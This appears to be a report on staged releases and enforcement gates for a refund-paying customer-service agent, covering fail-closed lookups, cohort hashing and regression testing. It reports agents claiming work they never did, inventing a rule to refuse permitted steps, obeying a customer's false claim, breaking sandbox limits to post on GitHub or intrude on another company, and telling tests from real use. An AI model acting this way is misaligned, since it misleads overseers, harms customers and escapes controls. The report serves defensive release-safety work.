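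Madatha tested the controls by breaking the rules on purpose. Rel(AI)Build caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with excessive permissions and all 20 forbidden commands or file paths. He designed these cases to match the detectors and stresses that the results give no information about how well the system works in practice.

### When the lookup fails

Sometimes the gateway requests the record and gets no response, or the record it gets is empty, damaged or out of date. Software that "fails closed" treats all of these as a refusal. This causes little disruption to customer service here, because the router falls back to release 14, the agent drafts a reply, and an employee makes the payment by hand as before. The router needs its own copy of the fallback setting so that this still works when the database is down.

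Software often fails open by accident. When Wang and colleagues examined ZTE's system before their changes, 7 of its 12 review-rule files were empty. With no rules to check, the software passed the work automatically, and from the outside the result looked the same as a successful review. The refund gateway should therefore require a complete record that explicitly allows the payment.

Default routing in the company's own software can cause the same problem as a floating label. If the router sends requests to the newest installed version by default, installing release 15 also releases it to all 20,000 requests a day. An employee must therefore pin the live service to release 14 before creating release 15. Otherwise, requests could go to release 15 until the pin is set.

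A stale copy is harder to notice than a missing record. To save time, software often keeps a local copy, called a cache, of data it reads frequently. Suppose the gateway refreshes its cache every five minutes and an employee withdraws release 15 just after a refresh. In the pilot, fewer than one request would arrive on average before the next refresh. After a general release, about 70 would arrive, and each could lead to a payment by the withdrawn version. The simplest solution is to use the cache for choosing a version but read the database directly before every payment. Even with 20,000 payments a day, that is only about one read every four seconds.

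The record can also cause an outage, as Cloudflare's oversized file did. The release service should check the format and size of a new revision before saving it, and the router should keep the last valid revision in case the new one is unreadable. That older copy can still supply release 14 for drafts, but it should not authorise payments.

### The same rule in a prompt

The company could instead add a line to the prompt: "Issue refunds only for pilot customers." This takes a minute, and a good model would follow it most of the time. That would be enough for a rule about tone, but not for one about refunds.

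The prompt rule has several weaknesses as a control on payments. Its meaning is unclear because the pilot consists of shops, not customers, and one person may buy from a pilot shop and a non-pilot shop in the same week. To apply the rule correctly, the model needs an up-to-date list of shops and has to match each request to it. Every new shop then means a prompt edit, which is a behaviour change that needs a new manifest and new tests. Withdrawing the payment tool at two in the morning would also mean editing the prompt.

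The rule also reaches the model as text, along with everything else it reads. A customer can falsely write that the shop joined the pilot on Monday. Honest text can also conflict with the rule, such as a shop policy that says "we refund damaged items immediately". The model has to work out which text takes priority, and it may get this wrong.

The agent also may not report its own version correctly. The provider finished training the model before the company assembled release 15, so the model could not have learned that name in training. It can repeat a version number from its prompt, but if an employee copies the prompt from release 14 and forgets to change that line, the agent will give the wrong version. The agent's statements cannot establish that it obeyed a rule, either. If it writes "I have not issued a refund", the company needs to check the payment service's records to confirm that.

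### How far instructions and gates differ in practice

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how often the failures described above occur. It studied the state of a task (which steps are done, blocked or cancelled) rather than the state of a release, but both involve the same choice between giving the model the facts as text and having software act on them.

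An agent received a plan for a purchasing project in which some steps depended on others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and asked again about steps that were already finished. The agent was supposed to carry out each permitted step once and refuse the rest. To carry out a step, it wrote a line with a job code and a new order number. A program, rather than another model, compared these lines with the correct answers, and the whole project counted as failed if the agent took one wrong action or missed one step.

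The researchers tested four versions of an agent with the same plan and model, changing only how the facts reached it. The first version had only the conversation so far. The second also saw an accurate checklist at every turn. In the third, software applied the checklist to the current request and added an instruction, such as "step 4 is already done, do not redo it". The fourth received the same instruction, and software also blocked any forbidden action. The table shows the share of projects without an error, with each figure based on 128 projects.

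| What the agent had | Larger model | Larger model, reasoning before each reply | Smaller model | Larger model, software-release project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% | 48% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% | 44% |
| Instruction for each request | 84% | 88% | 68% | 78% |
| Instruction and enforced gate | 98% | 95% | 98% | 93% |

The first three columns cover 10-step projects. The last covers a 15-step software release, including a canary rollout, and the checklist did not help in that project.

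In the 10-step projects, the larger model given only the conversation carried out 138 forbidden actions: 70 repeats of finished steps, 37 cancelled steps and 31 steps whose prerequisites were missing. It also missed 35 required steps. The checklist reduced the repeats to 25 but left the cancelled steps almost unchanged, at 36. In one 10-step project, the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done and then repeated it. With the gate, the agent attempted far fewer forbidden actions, and the software refused 23. So most of the improvement came from telling the agent clearly what to do, and refusals stopped many of the forbidden actions it still attempted.

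When Zhang and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where a company would normally write a rule like "issue refunds only for pilot customers", success without the gate fell from 84% to 39%. Success with the gate also fell, from 98% to 66%, because software can refuse a wrong action but cannot make the agent take the right one.

Several results favour the prompt. Once the larger model reasoned before each reply, it completed 80% of the 10-step projects with only the conversation. Adding the checklist, then the instruction, then the gate made no statistically significant difference over the previous version in each case, although success with the gate was still higher, at 95%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more capable model, completed all 32 projects with only the conversation when it reasoned and the plan stated clearly that each step happens once, although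 this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The scoring also favoured the gate somewhat, because it counted a job code as an action even if the agent quoted it while refusing. A second scoring method that allowed for this raised the instruction-only result from 84% to 90%, and the gate's remaining advantage for this model was no longer significant.

The project test was artificial, so the study also used the airline section of τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent serves simulated customers. This is the closest match to the refund tool, because the agent can change bookings and always has the airline's policy in its prompt. In 100 conversations with only the policy in its prompt, the larger model made 26 changes that broke the rules. When software also showed it which rules applied to the booking, it made 4. When software blocked the first attempt but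 allowed the agent to repeat it, it made 8. In one of these, the simulated customer said that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". With an enforced gate it made none, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%.

The same gate made no measurable difference for the smaller model. Only 7 of that model's 200 conversations contained a violation the gate could have caught. A company cannot know in advance whether the gate will help with its model, and changing the model can change whether it does. When payments are at stake, that seems a good enough reason to keep the gate even if it rarely refuses anything.

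The experiment also supports not taking the agent's word for what it has done. In one set of runs, the gate refused 86 actions by the smaller model, and in 70 of those cases the agent replied as though it had done the work. In those runs, the software told the agent about the refusal only on the next turn. When the software told the agent before it replied, none of 89 replies claimed finished work. In nine cases, the larger model declined a permitted step because of a "project terminated" clause it had invented.

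### What the model is told, and what it still decides

The model should be told about a rule even when the rule is enforced outside it. The refund agent will do better work if the software adds a line to each request stating that the agent can pay up to $50 for this order, or that it can only draft a reply. Otherwise the agent may promise a payment that the gateway then blocks. If the gateway blocks a payment, it should return the reason immediately so that the agent can tell the customer that an employee will look at the claim.

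The agent still makes the decisions that need judgement: whether the photo shows a broken lamp, whether the shop's policy covers the damage, how much to pay within the limit, when to pass the case to a person, and how to word the reply. It does not decide which release it is, which shops are in the pilot or how high the limit is. If the added line is wrong or the model misreads it, the customer may get a confusing answer, but the payment limits still apply.

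### When the outside rule is wrong

One objection to such rules is that they are crude. The $50 cap blocks a justified claim for $52 and allows any number of unjustified claims for $49. The airline test shows the same problem. Even with the gate, 35% of conversations included a change that was not in the correct solution, down from 54%. Many involved the wrong flight or payment details in a booking the customer was entitled to change, and a gate that checks eligibility cannot detect such errors.

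A rule can also rely on wrong facts, and enforcing it then makes things worse. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the gate's stored state, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per project, and to 41% with about two. Most of the damage came from the agent obeying wrong instructions, such as one that treated an unfinished step as done. The researchers later calculated that rebuilding the list of finished steps from the log of accepted work would have corrected 409 of the 417 affected decisions. This is a practical reason for the refund company to keep a log from which it can rebuild its records.

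Rewording the requests also caused errors, because the gate used a model to match each request to a step in the plan. The matching was still right about 98% of the time, but the share of perfect projects fell from 100% to 78%. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices when a planned task becomes due, a gate that enforced a model's judgement lowered the agent's score. With the smaller model, the gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct, and the agent scored 0.55, compared with 0.63 without any help.

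Writing the rules can also introduce errors. The airline gate would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's correct solutions. But when a model wrote the rules again from the same policy document, using an earlier rule format, the new set would have blocked 10 of them.

The release record avoids some of these problems because it contains only facts that software can look up. The shop ID comes from the connection, so no model has to interpret a request to find the cohort. The stage, expiry date and amount need no interpretation either. Judgments, such as whether a customer is being reasonable, do not belong in the record.

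Some companies use a second model to enforce rules that need interpretation. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Uber. Each agent has a written list of the kinds of request it may handle, and a separate, fairly small model checks every incoming message and every reply against that list. Madatha would object, since he argues that one unpredictable component cannot reliably control another. The results partly support both views. In a test of about 2,000 messages, the checker let through 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked when it was given a general description of the agent. A refined list cut this to 4.7%, while the share of legitimate messages blocked by mistake stayed at about 3.7%. The test took its labels from the same list that the checker applied, so the figures probably overstate the checker's accuracy.

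A check with a 4.7% error rate may be acceptable for keeping a support agent from giving medical advice, but it would be a poor way to decide which shops can receive automatic payments, because a database lookup gives an exact answer. The Uber system also doesn't inspect the tool calls between the message and the reply, so at the refund company a payment could go out before the second check began. The two methods can be used together, with the second model checking what the agent talks about and the gateway controlling payments.

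Uber's system first runs in shadow mode, where it observes real messages without blocking any, and Pal and colleagues use this period to find legitimate requests that the list has missed. The refund company could test a new payment limit in the same way, by counting the payments it would have refused over a week. An employee could then review those cases before the limit takes effect. Once it does, a customer with a justified $52 claim will still need to be paid, so the gateway should send refused payments to an employee who can pay them by hand.

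## Which workloads should receive a change first?

Somebody has to choose the cohort in a release record. The refund company could give release 15, the version that can pay refunds, to a random sample of its 20,000 daily requests, to a few shops that agreed to a trial, or only to requests about cheap orders. These options differ in how much damage they allow and in what the company can learn from them.

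### Ways to draw a cohort

| Basis | A cohort for the refund tool | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | A random 5% of requests | One person can meet both versions |
| User | Shoppers who have ordered before | It leaves out first-time buyers, whose claims may be harder to judge |
| Customer account | Three named shops | Their products and policies may be unusual |
| Task type | Items that arrived broken | Something has to classify each request first, and it can be wrong |
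| Tool | Release 15 for every shop, with pay-refund on for a few | The other changes in release 15 reach everyone at once |
| Data domain | Claims that need only the order record, not old conversations | The missing data may matter to the decision |
| Region | Shops in Canada | Language, currency and consumer law differ elsewhere |
| Value at stake | Orders worth up to $20 | People who make false claims may prefer larger sums |
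| Reversibility | Refunds as store credit, which the shop can cancel until someone spends it | Shoppers may react differently to money |

Teams usually combine several of these. In the five-ring example from Microsoft, each ring pairs a kind of user with a data centre. Internal users come first and find most of the bugs. Next come customers who use a wide range of the product, because they reach areas that the team doesn't test extensively. Public accounts in a larger data centre then expose problems of scale, and a later ring that includes European customers exposes international problems. The refund company could plan its own cohorts by asking which faults each new group could reveal that the last one could not.

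### Average effect and bounded harm

A random 5% of all requests and "refunds under $20 for one shop" may look equally cautious, but they answer different questions.

The random 5% is about 1,000 requests a day, with roughly the same mix of shops, products and complaints as the other 19,000. If the company finds ten wrong payments among them in a day, it can expect about 200 a day after a full release. It can also compare the sample with the other requests from the same dates. But the sample also includes its share of disputed and expensive claims. With only the $50 cap in place, release 15 could pay out as much as $50,000 in a day.

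The single shop sends perhaps 70 requests a day, and 25 of them concern orders under $20. Release 15 could therefore pay out at most $500 a day, and one employee can check every payment. The company finds out whether the money reaches the right card, whether the shop's accounts still balance, and how quickly someone notices a mistake. It learns very little about the error rate elsewhere, since a week without errors at this shop is poor evidence of how release 15 would handle a disputed $45 claim under another shop's policy.

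The $20 limit should apply to the order's value, which is in the database. If it applied only to the payment, the agent could settle a $45 claim with a $19 partial refund, and the trial would include a case the company meant to exclude.

The company can use the random sample to estimate the average effect of a full release, and the small cohort to limit harm while it looks for gross faults. Starting with the small cohort makes sense for a tool that pays out money, but the company could go straight to the random sample for a change in the wording of replies.

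### Assigning shops by hash

The company needs a random method that gives the same result every time it checks whether a shop is in the group. Drawing a new random number for each request would not do this. A common solution uses a hash, the kind of fingerprint that the router already uses to detect an edited prompt. Suppose the company serves 400 shops, 320 of them have agreed to automatic payments, and it wants 5% of those 320 in the group.

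1. The router tests whether the shop is eligible. The shop must have agreed to automatic payments, and it must not be the largest shop, which sends 3,000 requests a day. A 5% draw that happened to include that shop would cover about 3,600 requests a day instead of about 700.
2. The router joins the shop's permanent ID to a salt, a piece of text that belongs to this release alone. The result might be "refund-15:shop-1182".
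3. It hashes this text, treats the hash as a large number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 10,000. Every shop gets a number from 0 to 9,999, and the numbers spread out evenly.
4. It compares the number with a threshold. For 5% the threshold is 500. If shop 1182 gets 317, it is in the cohort, and a shop with 4,206 is not.
5. The software stores the result and uses it for all of that shop's requests. A conversation that began on release 15 therefore continues on release 15.

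The stored result only selects a version. If an employee withdraws release 15, the gateway refuses its payments whatever number the shop has.

The eligibility test should use only facts that were settled before release 15 handled anything. If the company dropped shops from the cohort after they complained, the remaining results would look better than they should. The company should also apply the same test to the comparison group. Otherwise it would be comparing shops that agreed to automatic payments with shops that refused.

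The company can widen the cohort just by raising the threshold. Raising it from 500 to 2,500 adds new shops and keeps every shop already in the cohort, so no shop switches back and forth between versions as the release grows.

The salt has to change between releases, because otherwise the same 16 or so shops would go first every time. They would take most of the risk, and any lasting effects of one trial would make the next trial's results harder to interpret. With a new salt for each release, a shop has about a 60% chance of never being in the first 5% across ten releases, and about a 1% chance of being in it three or more times. The choice is harder when release 16 repairs a fault in release 15. Keeping the old salt shows whether the repair works for the shops that had the problem, but exposes them to a second risk.

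### Account or request

The refund company should assign whole shops to a version, and its release database already prevents two versions from answering the same shop. A refund dispute can take several messages. If the company assigned each message separately, with a 5% chance of release 15, both versions would answer messages in about 19% of four-message disputes. Release 15 might tell a customer that it can pay the refund, and then release 14, which can't, would answer the next message.

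Shared memory can also distort the comparison. The agent keeps notes on earlier conversations, so release 14 could read a note that release 15 wrote. If those notes are misleading, some of the resulting mistakes would count against release 14, and the difference between the two releases would look smaller than it is.

Some effects also take time to build up. Over several weeks, shoppers may learn that a shop pays small claims immediately and start claiming more often. The company can see this only if the shop stays on one version long enough. If one owner runs four shops with shared staff and policies, the company should hash the owner's ID so that all four change versions together.

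Assigning by request works when each request stands alone and nobody would notice the difference, for example when the company tests a faster order lookup. Assigning 1,000 requests separately also usually gives a more precise comparison than assigning 16 whole shops that send the same number, because requests from one shop tend to resemble each other and one odd policy can affect all of them. Assigning by session is a compromise that keeps a conversation consistent, but a customer who returns the next day may get the other version.

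### A plan for the refund tool

The company begins with a shadow run of release 15 on all 20,000 daily requests. Employees still pay refunds by hand, so the company can compare the refunds that release 15 proposes with what the employees did. The shadow run includes the largest shop and the most awkward claims without risking anyone's money. The live release then has four stages.

| Stage | Cohort | Payments allowed | Requests a day | Daily payment limit | What the company wants to find out |
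|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One shop | Only on orders worth up to $20 | 70, of which 25 qualify for payment | $300 | Whether payments work and the shop's accounts balance |
| 2 | Three pilot shops, including the first | Up to $50 per request | 200 | $4,000 | Whether the agent copes with different products and policies |
| 3 | The pilot shops and a random 5% of eligible shops | Up to $50 per request | About 900 | $18,000 | How often it pays wrongly at ordinary shops, compared with similar shops on release 14 |
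| 4 | Every shop that agreed | Up to $50 per request | About 16,500 | Set for each shop | Whether rare faults appear, and whether the system copes with the volume |

The first shop should have a clear returns policy and someone who will check the payments each day. If each check takes two minutes, the 25 possible payments in stage 1 take less than an hour. The 200 requests in stage 2 take nearly seven hours, about one person's working day. From stage 3 the company can only check a sample, so it should have found the obvious faults before then.

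In stage 3, the company reports the pilot shops' results separately because it picked those shops by hand, and adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate. It can widen the stage from 5% to 25% by raising the threshold, which avoids a jump from 900 requests a day to 16,500. Each stage should last until the company has seen enough requests to trust the result.

At stage 4, the 80 shops that did not agree get a separate record that omits pay-refund. The largest shop joins last because it sends more requests than all of stage 3. Claims over $50 still go to an employee because no stage has tested them with real payments.

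### Who the early cohorts leave out

Staff are convenient first users, but they know how the agent works and want it to succeed. An employee testing release 15 will probably write one clear message with a good photo attached, while a real customer may send three angry messages about two different orders. Shops that volunteer are also likely to differ from the rest, perhaps in having tidier policies or fewer disputes.

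The random draw in stage 3 removes only part of this bias. It samples fairly from the 320 shops that agreed, but the other 80 may have refused because they get more false claims. The company can't assume the results apply to those 80 shops.

Even in a representative sample, easy tasks can hide a high error rate on hard ones. Suppose 95% of claims concern a single item, and release 15 gets one in 200 of these wrong. The other 5% concern bundles, where the agent has to work out the price of one part, and it gets one in ten wrong. The overall error rate is just under 1%, which may look acceptable. At a pilot shop that sells no bundles, the problem would not appear. The company therefore needs to count errors separately for each type of claim and make sure the cohort includes every type.

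A random sample can miss small customers by chance. If eight eligible shops write their policies in Finnish, there is a 66% chance that none of them is in the first 5%. At 25%, the chance is still about 10%. Sampling requests instead of shops doesn't solve this, because a shop that sends one refund request a day has an almost even chance of never appearing in a two-week 5% sample.

The usual remedy is to divide the shops into groups first, for example by language and size, and draw from each group separately. This guarantees that a Finnish shop takes part, but one small shop produces so few requests that only a major fault would show up. An employee who reads Finnish should review every request from that shop.

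### When cohorts affect each other

A comparison between cohorts is reliable only if neither affects the other. At the refund company, one could easily affect the other. If release 15 handles 900 requests a day that used to take an employee two minutes each, it frees up to 30 hours of staff time. Employees may use that time to check release 14's drafts more carefully. Release 14's results would then improve because of release 15, and the company would underestimate the benefit of the new release. Assigning a separate team to each cohort would prevent this but would be somewhat less efficient.

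The influence can also make the new version look worse. If someone posts on a forum that certain shops pay small claims within seconds, people with false claims will go to those shops. Release 15 would show a rise in fraud, part of which had moved from elsewhere.

An agent can also affect people outside the group that uses it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which only some of the company's staff could use. During an internal test, the model found a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. It had been told to post the results only to the company's internal Slack. After an hour of trying, it found a hole in its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions said to do. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and several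 later record entries cite it, including one from a test of Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

The damage in that case was slight, but the cohort limited only who could use the model. Limiting what the model could reach would have required a working network control. For the refund tool, the gateway sets that limit.

### Who takes the risk

The refund company gains most from automatic payments, but the shop loses money when a payment is wrong, and the shopper loses money when a refusal is wrong. In the early stages, the company could reasonably cover the wrong payments itself. If 1% of the 900 daily requests in stage 3 led to a wrong payment, covering them would cost at most $450 a day.

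Microsoft recommends opt-in so that users can decide how soon they get a change, and acknowledges that this passes the decision about risk to them. That is fair only if the users know what could go wrong. In its example, Microsoft prefers free accounts for the second outside ring. This is understandable for a display bug, because free users have paid nothing for the service, but it would be a bad rule for refunds. The shops on the cheapest plan may be the least able to absorb a loss, so giving them changes first would protect the company's income by putting the risk on those a mistake would hurt most.

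A shop can agree to a trial because it has a contract with the company. Its customers have no such contract and will probably never hear about the trial. The company can at least tell them that software made the decision and how to reach a person. Customers would learn about automatic payments after a full release anyway, so telling them during the trial brings it closer to the conditions the company is trying to predict, even though some may respond by making doubtful claims.

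Consent isn't practical for every change. Nobody expects a shop to approve a new greeting, and limiting a trial to people who agree brings back the volunteer bias. A sensible rule is to ask for consent when a change could make someone lose money or access that they would not easily get back.

### What companies report about their own rollouts

Most published accounts of staged release for agents come from companies describing their own products, so they are better evidence of what teams do than of how well those practices work.

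Eclipse LMOS's *Agent Lifecycle Management*, the documentation of an open-source platform for running several agents together, describes releasing changes to particular channels or customer groups. In its example, a support agent's new feature works well in text but needs changes for telephone calls, so developers release it on the web first and adapt it before turning it on for callers. Developers can also test a new version on a small group of callers to check that it replies quickly enough. Channels are natural cohorts because software can always identify which channel a request came through. But good results on the web would not reveal a long pause on the telephone, so the telephone channel needs its own trial.

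Snowflake, a data company, gave an AI assistant to about 6,000 of its own sales and marketing staff. Snowflake's *From Pilot to 6,000 Users* (2026) describes a pilot that checked quality, a beta that checked whether people kept using the assistant, and a wider launch in mid-September 2025. The company counted more than 15 kinds of role among these employees and built the launch version for three, which made up about half of the staff. It chose those roles based on audience size and the work each needed, rather than on low risk. That choice is defensible for an assistant that answers questions and makes no payments.

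More than 70% of the beta users came back each week. Snowflake notes that people who join pilots and betas tend to be eager to try new tools, so this figure is probably higher than it would be for typical users. About a quarter of the launch users tried the assistant within two weeks. By the end of the year that share had risen to nearly 77%, and to over 90% in the three main roles, after executives promoted the assistant and sales leaders received weekly reports on its use. These numbers measure adoption and do not show how often the assistant was right.

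Sierra sells a platform on which companies build customer-service agents. Its *Release governance* describes "split traffic" releases, which are canary releases. Sierra says a large airline, a travel marketplace and a fintech company already use the feature, but it doesn't name them or give any results. It also doesn't specify whether the feature splits traffic by conversation, customer or account, which matters a lot for an agent with memory.

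Sierra distinguishes split releases from experiments. An experiment finds the best version, and a split release then introduces it safely. The distinction is helpful, but a team that stops comparing versions once the experiment ends may miss a fault that appears only at larger scale. The controlled rollout that Xia and colleagues developed at Microsoft avoids this by running a new comparison in each ring.

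### Access groups at AI developers

Companies that develop large models also start with selected groups, often people they trust, who may not resemble later users.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* says that the company's own staff used the model for weeks before launch. On 3 September 2026 a limited set of organisations got access, and OpenAI promised the model to paying ChatGPT users and developers over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) identified those first organisations as members of Daybreak Access, a programme for selected organisations. Notebookcheck quotes OpenAI as saying that buying extra credits did not give subscribers early access. For large companies, access was off by default, and an administrator who turned it on could restrict the agent to approved websites and applications.

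The second process covered Astra's advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI had concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get these capabilities first, followed by approved defenders through an access tier called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get a version that refuses more requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company declined to name the first organisations to get access and would widen access once it was confident of "the right calibration".

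A trusted group can show whether the safeguards block too much legitimate work. It is a poor test of misuse, because OpenAI selected its members for being unlikely to misuse the model. From a month without incidents among vetted defenders, OpenAI would learn little about what would happen if anyone could use the same capabilities. It needs other evidence for that, such as the results of its own deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards.

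Anthropic applies different safeguards to different groups of users. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced this arrangement in June, and the company kept it for the 5.1 versions in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity work, while Mythos has looser safeguards for approved organisations. A release manifest would list the same model for both, with different constraints.

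These groups differ from the stages in the refund plan because a member of the public may never receive Mythos. Anthropic has not presented it as a trial for a version that everyone will eventually get. The approved group has grown, though. Mythos 5 first went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By late June, more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). In September, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) still described Mythos 5.1 as limited to certain US organisations.

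OpenAI's long-horizon model had the narrowest access. After the GitHub post and other incidents, the company paused internal use, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored only limited internal access, the stage at which the problems had begun. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. This is modest evidence because it comes from a small, closely watched group. But limited release to the same group had exposed the original failures after OpenAI's standard tests missed them.

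Internal use still needs limits, because agents that only staff use can reach systems outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents used only by its staff broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused much of the work in its research clusters and reviewed the workloads one by one before restoring them.

Both developers changed their access groups again in November. On 5 November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security testing. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all approved Red customers would get the model over the coming weeks, and that the older GPT-5.6 Cyber became available to all approved Red customers the same day. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After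 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not stay within its authorised scope well enough.

Being left out of an early group can also be harmful. *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, in The Vanguard USA, relays TechCrunch reporting that some security researchers complained the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed. With the refund tool, the shops that go first take the risk, but here the risk may fall on the people who have to wait, so a slower release does not automatically make them safer.

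Anthropic has relaxed its limits in several ways. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, announced larger verification programmes for organisations that want Mythos. On 30 November, the company opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through a government cloud service, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Anthropic's own figures, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

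The same report describes access that depends on the tool instead of the user. Enterprise customers who have not gone through cybersecurity verification do not get open access to the stronger model, Mythos 5.2, but they can use it inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them.

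## What evidence should a change need before it reaches more workloads?

The company has to start judging release 15 before the release pays any refunds. It can test the release on old claims whose right answers it knows, then run it in shadow on copies of today's claims, and only then let a canary pay real refunds. Each step is closer to real use and puts more at risk, so a candidate that fails one step should not move on to the next.

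| Evidence | What the company can learn about release 15 | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Whether it still handles known cases, including rare and dangerous ones | How often each case occurs, and what it does with cases nobody saved |
| Shadow run | What it would do with today's mix of claims | How customers, shops and the payment service respond to actions it never took |
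| Canary | What happens when it really pays | Whether it has faults that are too rare or too slow to have appeared yet |

### Regression tests

The refund company might keep 1,000 old claims, each with an agreed decision, and rerun them as regression tests after every change. The set can include cases that would take months to turn up in live traffic, such as two people claiming for the same parcel. But because employees chose the cases by hand, the pass rate is a poor guide to the error rate on real claims.

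An agent's output varies between runs, so one run per case is not enough. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive, which means there are too few runs to tell a real decline from chance. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in the pass rate takes about 100 runs of each test scenario. Fifty scenarios would need 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for agents that cost $5 to $15 a run. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. A refund decision is a short job, so the refund company's cost is probably nearer to three cents a run.

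Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the tests from obvious features such as exam-style questions. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The refund company should build its test cases from real messages, without correcting typos or adding missing order numbers.

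### Tasks that flip

Song's example of the product-review agent showed how a rising pass rate can hide a new fault. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) counts the changes case by case. A case that flips from pass to fail between the incumbent and the candidate is a regression, and one that flips from fail to pass is a fix. The total number of passes changes by the fixes minus the regressions, so it rises whenever there are more fixes than regressions, however many regressions there are.

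AgentDevel is a program that improves an agent in rounds. It runs the current version on a set of development tasks, and a language model that cannot see the agent's prompt or code describes what went wrong. The program then builds one candidate, runs it on the same tasks and counts the flips. On StableToolBench, a public test of tool use, it built 11 candidates and accepted eight. The table shows five of these rounds.

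| Round | Fixes | Regressions | Change in passes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | +34 | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | +14 | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | −6 | Rejected |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | +3 | Accepted |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | −1 | Rejected |

The candidate in round 3 fixed more tasks than any other. It passed 14 more tasks overall than the version in use, so a team that looked only at the average would have accepted it. But it also broke 28 tasks, 4% of those that had worked. If these were refund claims, 28 customers who would have got a correct answer from the old version would now get a wrong one.

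Over the whole process, the agent's score on StableToolBench rose from 54.0% to 73.5%, and its scores on three other benchmarks roughly doubled. Those gains come from the full method, but a separate experiment measured the effect of the flip check alone. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the accepted versions had 18 regressions with the check and 95 without it. The final score on unseen tasks was 34.2% with the check and 35.0% without it. The check therefore reduced regressions, but may have slightly lowered average performance. Zhang also reports four "bad releases" without the check and none with it. That difference is largely expected, because the paper defines a bad release as one with too many regressions, which is what the check rejects.

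Some flips happen by chance. If two identical agents each have a 95% chance of getting any given claim right, a single run of each on 1,000 claims would show about 48 regressions and 48 fixes. AgentDevel records only one pass or fail per task, but its accepted rounds had two to five regressions, so the 28 in round 3 were probably real. The refund company should run each case several times before calling it a regression. It should also mark cases where even one confirmed regression blocks the release, such as a second payment for the same order, because a plain count gives a duplicate payment the same weight as a clumsy greeting.

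### A statistical gate

AgentDevel evaluates each candidate on the same tasks used to build it. In the WebArena experiment, the final agent scored 78.5% on those tasks but only 34.2% on unseen ones. The unseen tasks may have been harder, but such a large gap suggests that the changes were fitted to the familiar tasks.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a stricter procedure for agents that propose changes to themselves. The procedure would work equally well for an employee's edit.

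1. Before any testing, the team chooses a main measure and the smallest gain worth having. It also chooses protected measures, each with the largest loss it will tolerate.
2. It freezes the candidate and draws fresh test cases that nobody used to build it.
3. The candidate and a comparison version handle the same cases, and the usual grader, often a language model, scores both from 0 to 1.
4. On a second fresh set, the calibration sample, a more trusted procedure such as human review scores the answers too. The team can then estimate how far the usual grader exaggerates the candidate's advantage.
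5. The team calculates a lower bound on the true gain. The bound must reach the required gain on at least one main measure, and it must not fall below the tolerated loss on any protected measure.

The candidate must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on its permissions, regardless of its scores. It is compared with the incumbent on the main measure, but with a fixed older version on protected measures. If protected measures were also compared with the incumbent, ten successive releases could each lose one point, stay within a two-point margin, and leave the agent ten points worse.

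The lower bound is:

```
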